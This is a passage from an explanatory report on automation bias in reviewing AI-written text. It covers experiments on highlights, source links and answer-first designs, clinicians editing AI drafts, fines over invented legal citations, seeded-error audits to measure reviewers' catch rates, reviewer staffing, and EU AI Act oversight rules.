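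Blanchard and colleagues think sources help because they make checking easier. A link to a 40-page record saves little effort. Showing the relevant passage beside the AI's sentence would save more, because a doctor could spot a mismatch such as "severe" and "moderate" without leaving the page. Kim and colleagues suggested placing sources above the explanation so that people notice them first, but did not test this.

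Some of Theta's explanations also contradicted themselves. In one, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, participants got 30% right, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, and their questions may have been easier. Still, a program could flag contradictions for readers, such as when a summary lists no allergies in one paragraph and a penicillin allergy in the next.

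### Highlighted passages

Highlighting shows readers which words to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people choose between two SUVs by comparing cargo space with length. In their first experiment, the AI tool tended to give one large car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. When choosing between that car and another, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. Nobody searched again after getting the wrong figure, although it was implausibly small.

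In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool based on GPT-3. One group saw no highlights, another saw red highlights on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green highlights on the other measurements. On the task where the tool tended to err, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights only and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the routine tasks was similar in all three groups.

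The highlights worked by prompting people to search again. The clearest evidence comes from people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query. On the error-prone task, 15 of the 31 who saw highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't. The highlights also prompted a few unnecessary checks of correct answers. On the previous task, where the tool was right, 5 of 24 people with highlights followed up, compared with 2 of 19 without them.

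This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, but the researchers had made the highlights unusually accurate. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so a reader who checked a red mark was likely to find an error.

Bo and colleagues tested highlights without that advantage. They marked words in GPT-4o's advice in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A word can have a low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so many of these marks probably had nothing to do with errors. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights resisted 62% of the bad advice, compared with 44% in the control group. They also followed less of the good advice, 52% compared with 66%, though this difference could be due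 to chance. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. Their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

A hospital would probably do better to highlight the claims that an automatic check has flagged, because the check at least compares the text with the record. But in the earlier example with 3% of claims wrong, only about one in five flagged claims was actually wrong. Readers who looked into the flagged claims would therefore find far fewer errors per claim checked than the car buyers did.

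### Saying where the system tends to fail

Readers can also learn which kinds of content to distrust. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, labeled satellite images, or identified birds. Two thirds had help from a simulated AI that they believed was 90% accurate. In each task, the AI was wrong on most items of two types, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Half of the people with the AI saw a note on those items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type.

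Blanchard and colleagues found that people with the notes did better than people without any AI in two of the three tasks, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who had the AI without notes. People with the notes corrected the AI's errors significantly more often on only one of the six difficult types, a pair of similar woodpecker species, and there the notes only brought them back to about the accuracy of people with no AI. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that the notes improved error detection and appropriate reliance in all three tasks.

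The result for hotel reviews is the most discouraging. The AI was 20% accurate on one type of review, and each review had only two possible labels, so people could have been right 80% of the time on that type by always choosing the opposite label. Yet the notes made no significant difference there. People may need time to learn how to use such notes, since accuracy rose over the 30 items in the two tasks where the notes seemed to help.

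For summaries, a note could warn doctors that hallucinations tend to concentrate in the treatment plan. A hospital could easily write this note from the results of an audit. But Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings on classification tasks, not summaries, so the hospital would have to test whether the note leads doctors to check the plan.

None of these designs marks omissions, because missing text can't be highlighted or hedged. Stating which sources the system used might help a little. Blanchard and colleagues report that telling people no source data exist has changed what they do, but doubt that a chatbot would volunteer this information. The software around a summarising tool could add a statement about sources, since it can record which documents it passes to the model. A doctor who saw "based on 14 of 240 notes" would know that the summary may be incomplete, but not that it left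 out a kidney transplant work-up.

### Answering or reading first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several on nutrition decisions in 2021 and found that they can reduce overreliance. One common version makes people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is probably not enough to stop them from following bad advice. All participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and the control group still followed more than half of the bad advice. The 46 physicians in the other experiment also answered first, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may still have helped.

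Bo and colleagues also tested advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions, people resisted 63% of the bad advice, up from 44%, and followed 58% of the good advice, down from 66%. On the bean task, where the advice left out the last step of the calculation, people spent nearly twice as long, relative to their first attempt, as the control group did.

These designs are hard to apply to a summary, because a doctor can't guess the contents of an unread chart. The closest equivalent is to have the doctor read the chart before the summary. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied read-first and write-first designs for producing text based on a source document, where some of the AI's suggestions contained hallucinations. The study recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or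 corrected the AI's text. An operator could log the same actions in a real product. But a doctor who reads the whole chart first has little use for the summary. Requiring the doctor to read only one short section first, such as current medicines, would preserve more of the time the summary saves.

### What the extra effort costs

One objection to these designs is that friction makes people reject good output or abandon the tool. The table gives the share of cases in which people reached the right answer or, for the LSAT, made the right decision about advice they disagreed with.

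| Design | AI wrong, without and with the design | AI right, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | 44%, 56% | 66%, 71% |
| Highlights, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | 44%, 62% | 66%, 52% |
| Unstated answer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | 44%, 63% | 66%, 58% |
| Links added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 17%, 23% | 78%, 80% |
| Highlights, choice of car (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 26%, 53% to 58% | About the same |

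The objection partly holds for the highlights and unstated answers on the LSAT. If the AI is right in a share r of the disagreements, people decide correctly in 0.66r + 0.44(1 − r) of them without highlights and in 0.52r + 0.62(1 − r) with highlights. Highlights therefore lead to more correct decisions only when r is below about 56%, and unstated answers only when r is below about 70%. A good tool would often be right in more than 70% of disagreements.

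But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Suppose that the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements. Highlights would then make people reject 126 more pieces of good advice and accept 18 fewer pieces of bad advice. The highlights would be worthwhile if following bad advice did at least seven times as much harm as ignoring good advice. For unstated answers, the ratio is about four. A wrong drug dose could easily meet either threshold, unlike a clumsy sentence in meeting minutes. These ratios are rough, because the drops in the use of good advice were not statistically significant.

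It is harder to judge whether people would abandon the tool, because participants had to use whichever version they got, so their ratings are the best available hint. All three designs tested by Bo and colleagues made the advice seem less helpful. The car buyers gave slightly lower ratings with highlights, but the differences could have been due to chance. In the experiment on medical questions, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the tool from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. Microsoft advises designers to test such measures with their own users because the measures can backfire.

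The experiments were also too short to show much about whether the benefits last. Sessions took about 15 minutes in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Cabrera and colleagues, and about ten minutes in the study by Bo and colleagues. A doctor might see the same highlight thousands of times in a year and learn to use it better or to ignore it. Blanchard and colleagues report that field studies of AI tools that organisations offer to the public are rare. A hospital could run a field study by randomly assigning doctors to different versions of the screen for several months and comparing how many known errors they correct.

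### Feedback to and from readers

In most of these experiments, people never learned which answers had been wrong. Since people seem to adjust to an unreliable adviser only when they get feedback, a product could also show them the verified results of its audits. Readers might see, for example, that reviewers checked 1,100 claims last month and found 33 errors, 20 of them in medication lists. This would help readers judge how often checking is worthwhile, and where. If the tool is good, showing only its low error rate could make readers too trusting. Showing real examples of its mistakes, each next to the source, might counter this.

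Feedback from readers is more useful if it identifies the sentence that is wrong. With a button beside each line, a doctor could mark "moderate" as wrong in one click, and the software could save the claim, the source passage and the model version together. A thumbs-down on the whole summary would leave someone else to find the error. The software could also warn the next doctor who opens the summary that a colleague has disputed the line. The warning might prevent more harm than the feedback does, since fixing the model could take weeks. A disputed line still needs checking, because the colleague may be mistaken.

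A product can uncover errors that readers don't notice by asking a random sample of readers to compare one randomly chosen sentence with its source, with both on the screen. Suppose it asks 1,000 readers, 400 respond, and 12 find an error. The estimated error rate is 3% of sentences, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. If readers catch only 70% of the errors put in front of them, the true rate is closer to 4.3%. The estimate could also be biased if the 600 who did not respond had different summaries, perhaps because they were busier or had sicker patients.

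Readers have to check the source to answer "Does this passage support this sentence?", whereas they can answer "Was this summary helpful?" from an impression of the text. The first question takes perhaps 20 seconds to answer, so an operator could ask it of each reader about once a week without causing much annoyance. To catch omissions, which this question would miss, the operator could instead show some readers a passage from the source and ask whether the summary should have included it.

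## Professional review and its limits

Readers can ignore a question on the screen, so hospitals and law firms often require a trained person to approve the text before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. But a doctor's signature on a note or a lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't by itself show how many errors the signer caught or missed.

### Doctors who edit AI drafts

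Professional review can remove most errors. Human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech. Speech-recognition errors are probably easier to notice than a language model's, though, because they are often misheard words that make no sense in context.

In the NYU Langone test, trainee doctors made rushed edits to accounts of hospital stays without knowing which were written by AI and which by physicians. The AI's accounts had more errors than the physicians' after editing, but Small and colleagues report that the trainees changed less of the AI's text, 31.5% compared with 44.8%. William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct.

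That may be what happened, but the senior doctors rated only the edited versions, so their ratings cannot show whether the trainees overlooked more errors in the AI's accounts or those accounts contained more errors to begin with. The difference in editing is also less clear than it looks, because the AI's accounts were longer and the number of characters the trainees changed did not differ significantly between the two sets.

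In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) checked 50 drafts by a small language model at a hospital in Seoul and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Six emergency physicians each edited that draft. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced physician left it in.

One error and six people are too few to establish that experience matters. The reviewers had also written their own notes on the same 50 patients earlier that day, with an hour's break in between, so a doctor who had not just read the case might have been more likely to miss the splint. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each note with the AI's help and 69.5 seconds without it.

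The physicians' editing may also have made the notes slightly worse. Raters who did not know which version was which scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The physicians had made the notes more concise and may have cut some accurate details. These differences were no longer statistically significant when the team counted only each rater's first look at a case.

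Advice on a diagnosis is harder to review than a draft note, because the doctor has no single document to compare it with. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points.

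If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice. No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong half the time, but the loss per error might be no smaller with a more accurate tool, because rarer errors are harder to spot.

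### Invented citations in court

Doctors' failed reviews seldom become public, but lawyers' often do, because the judge and the other side can look up every case that a brief cites. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, usually fake citations. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

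The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Damien Charlotin, the researcher who keeps the list, attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. The latest figures will probably rise, because older decisions are still being found. The list grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23, although, based on the quarterly figures, courts probably issued only about 700 of these decisions in that time. The list covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

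A drop in fake citations does not necessarily mean a drop in errors. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so checking that they exist would not reveal these errors.

Judges hold the person who signs a court filing responsible for it, even if AI wrote the text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them when challenged. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 for failing as gatekeepers and for continuing to defend the citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts treat such citations as a professional's failure to verify, not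 as an excusable fault in a tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse".

A specialised legal product is no defence either. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes a federal appeals court's warning that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider. The penalty often depends on what the lawyer does next. Another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. (Some entries on Charlotin's list are only warnings.)

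The threat of a fine gives lawyers a strong reason to check AI output, but they may still lack the time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief that cited invented authorities. A judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules and fined two of them. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility but said he had received the brief at the last minute, so his approval could hardly have worked as a check. The stakes can also be much higher than a fine. In New Mexico, ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer used in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

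Software can do part of the checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. A program can check that an authority exists, and one free tool that Hicks describes does this by comparing citations with more than 18 million known ones. Someone still has to read the case to check that it is cited accurately.

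### Why edit rates are ambiguous

Hospitals have no opposing lawyers to find their errors, so managers may look at how much doctors change the drafts, which software can record automatically. Taylor and colleagues report that doctors at UC Davis changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.1% of 494 rated notes in a Hawaiian pilot of another AI scribe went into the record unedited. The pilot relied on the doctors' own checks to judge safety, so a note with an error that its doctor overlooked would have counted as sound.

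A low edit rate can mean good drafts or inattentive review. The UC Davis doctor who changed 1.9% of the words may have had simple cases, or may have signed without reading. A high rate is no clearer. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found corrections to names, doses and test details, but also long paragraphs turned into bullet lists and text moved from one section to another. Ear, nose and throat doctors at UC Davis changed a median of 34.4% of the words, and family doctors changed 8.3%, though both groups gave the drafts about the same quality scores. (The first figure comes from only 21 notes.)

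Replies to patients show the same problem. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a Dutch-speaking setting, clinicians started from the AI's draft for 529 of 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. One clinician added sympathy for a patient's stomach flu and changed the advice on when to send a stool sample from three weeks after the illness to four. A count of edited words would not separate the medical change from the added sympathy. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and extraneous details in such drafts both add to doctors' editing.

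Even a count limited to real corrections would be ambiguous, because

share of drafts corrected = share with an error × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose that 5% of the drafts on one ward contain a serious error and the doctors catch 80% of those errors. On another ward, 16% of the drafts contain a serious error and the doctors catch 25%. Both wards correct 4% of their drafts, but the first ward files 1% of its drafts with an error still in them, and the second files 12%.

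Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign that vigilance is changing. That seems sensible, but to interpret a change, the hospital would also need to know what share of errors doctors catch.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports measure how often baggage screeners catch threats by using software that inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could do the same with seeded errors, for example by changing "severe" to "moderate" in a summary and recording whether the doctor changes it back. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers correct.

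If a department's reviewers correct 28 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Suppose they also corrected 84 real errors in the same period. The drafts then probably contained about 84 / 0.7 = 120 real errors, of which 36 got through. Given the interval, the number that got through could be from about 18 to 70.

Planting errors in summaries to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Errors from past audits are better for this than invented ones. Swapped words are easy to plant, but many real errors are omissions, so a hospital should also delete facts from some summaries and calculate a separate catch rate for those.

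Seeding errors takes too long to show how well an individual reviewer catches them. A doctor who signs 20 summaries a day, with one seeded error per hundred, sees about one a week, so collecting 40 results would take most of a year. Seeding more errors would be faster, but people find errors more easily when they are common, so the test would overstate the doctor's usual catch rate. The extra vigilance might still be worthwhile.

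The main danger is that a planted error affects a patient's care. The software should keep the clean version, reveal the planted error as soon as the doctor signs, and prevent anyone from filing the altered text. A doctor could still act on the error between reading and signing, for instance by cancelling a referral. A safer approach is to plant errors only in summaries of patients who have gone home and whose correct summary is already on file. Reviewers may read those less carefully than summaries of current patients, which would make the catch rate look too low. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, and should get the results as feedback. If managers used the results to discipline staff, reviewers would have a reason to look for planted errors and neglect everything else.

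### A second reader

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and miss errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Both have to start from the original draft, without seeing each other's changes.

The overlap between two reviewers' corrections also gives an estimate of the catch rate without planting known errors. If one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same, then the first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests that the first catches 75% of errors. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors, using the same calculation biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Together the two reviewers found 36, so about four remain.

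The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they often will. In Seoul, six of the 50 drafts left something out. Song and colleagues found that 21 of the 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand for those patients also lacked the item missing from the draft. They take this to mean that the items were not critical to safety. It also suggests that a second doctor would often fail to restore what the first had missed.

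Second reading doubles the cost, so it makes most sense for a small sample, or for documents where an error could do serious harm.

### How many reviewers a hospital needs

A hospital that can't read everything carefully can direct its reviewers to the riskiest drafts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a similar idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with planted errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic light helped.

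Suppose a hospital produces 300 discharge summaries a day and 5% of them, or 15, contain a serious error. A full review takes 13 minutes, as at NYU, where trainees had ten minutes for the record and three for editing. A quick look takes 32 seconds, the median in Seoul. All the other figures in this example are invented. A full review catches 80% of errors and a quick look catches 30%. An automatic check flags the riskiest fifth of the summaries, which contains 60% of the errors. Each reviewer can spend six hours a day reviewing.

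| Plan | Hours a day | Reviewers | Errors caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 300 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Full review of the riskiest 60, quick look at the rest | 15.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Full review of all 300 | 65 | 11 | 12 |

Moving from the first plan to the second takes under three hours of work for each extra error caught. Moving from the second to the third takes nearly 17 hours for each, which few hospitals would pay for unless the errors were very dangerous. But the second plan would catch only six errors if its automatic check were no better than picking summaries at random.

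Review time matters as much as catch rates. *For the record* reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that speed, four reviewers could handle all 300 summaries, but they might not catch as many errors as reviewers with 13 minutes.

This is also the reason to limit how many summaries each reviewer gets. A reviewer can complete 27 full reviews in six hours. If a manager assigns 40, each summary gets nine minutes, but the signatures look the same. A hospital that runs out of reviewers would do better to release some summaries marked as unreviewed than to have someone sign them in a hurry.

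### Reports that reach the developer

When a doctor corrects a summary, that patient's record improves, but the tool may make the same mistake at another hospital. The developer can fix the problem only after hearing about it. NYU's study reached Epic, the tool's developer. Small and colleagues say that NYU and Epic have since updated the tool so that each fact in a draft has a citation to the note it came from.

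Rare errors are especially hard to recognise from one hospital's reports. Suppose a tool makes a certain error in one of every 10,000 summaries, and 20 hospitals each produce 5,000 summaries a month. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors and report half of those, each hospital will file a report about once every seven months, and its staff will probably treat the error as a fluke. A developer that received all the reports would get three a month and could see a pattern.

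For this to work, hospitals have to report errors that reviewers caught in time as well as those that did harm, and contracts should require the developer to warn its other customers. The developer still won't hear about errors that every reviewer missed, so reports can't replace random audits.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months, and tell the developer about risks and serious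 incidents.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone may have died as a result.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since the physicians in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours and still followed wrong advice. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The reporting rule also works only if someone connects the harm to the AI. If a patient's valve operation came too late because a summary had the wrong grade, the hospital might never trace the delay to the summary.

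Many summarising tools fall outside these rules. Software that summarises medical charts is high-risk mainly if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research facts and law, but not ordinary search overviews or the drafting tools that lawyers use.

The Act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check which timetable applies to its tool.
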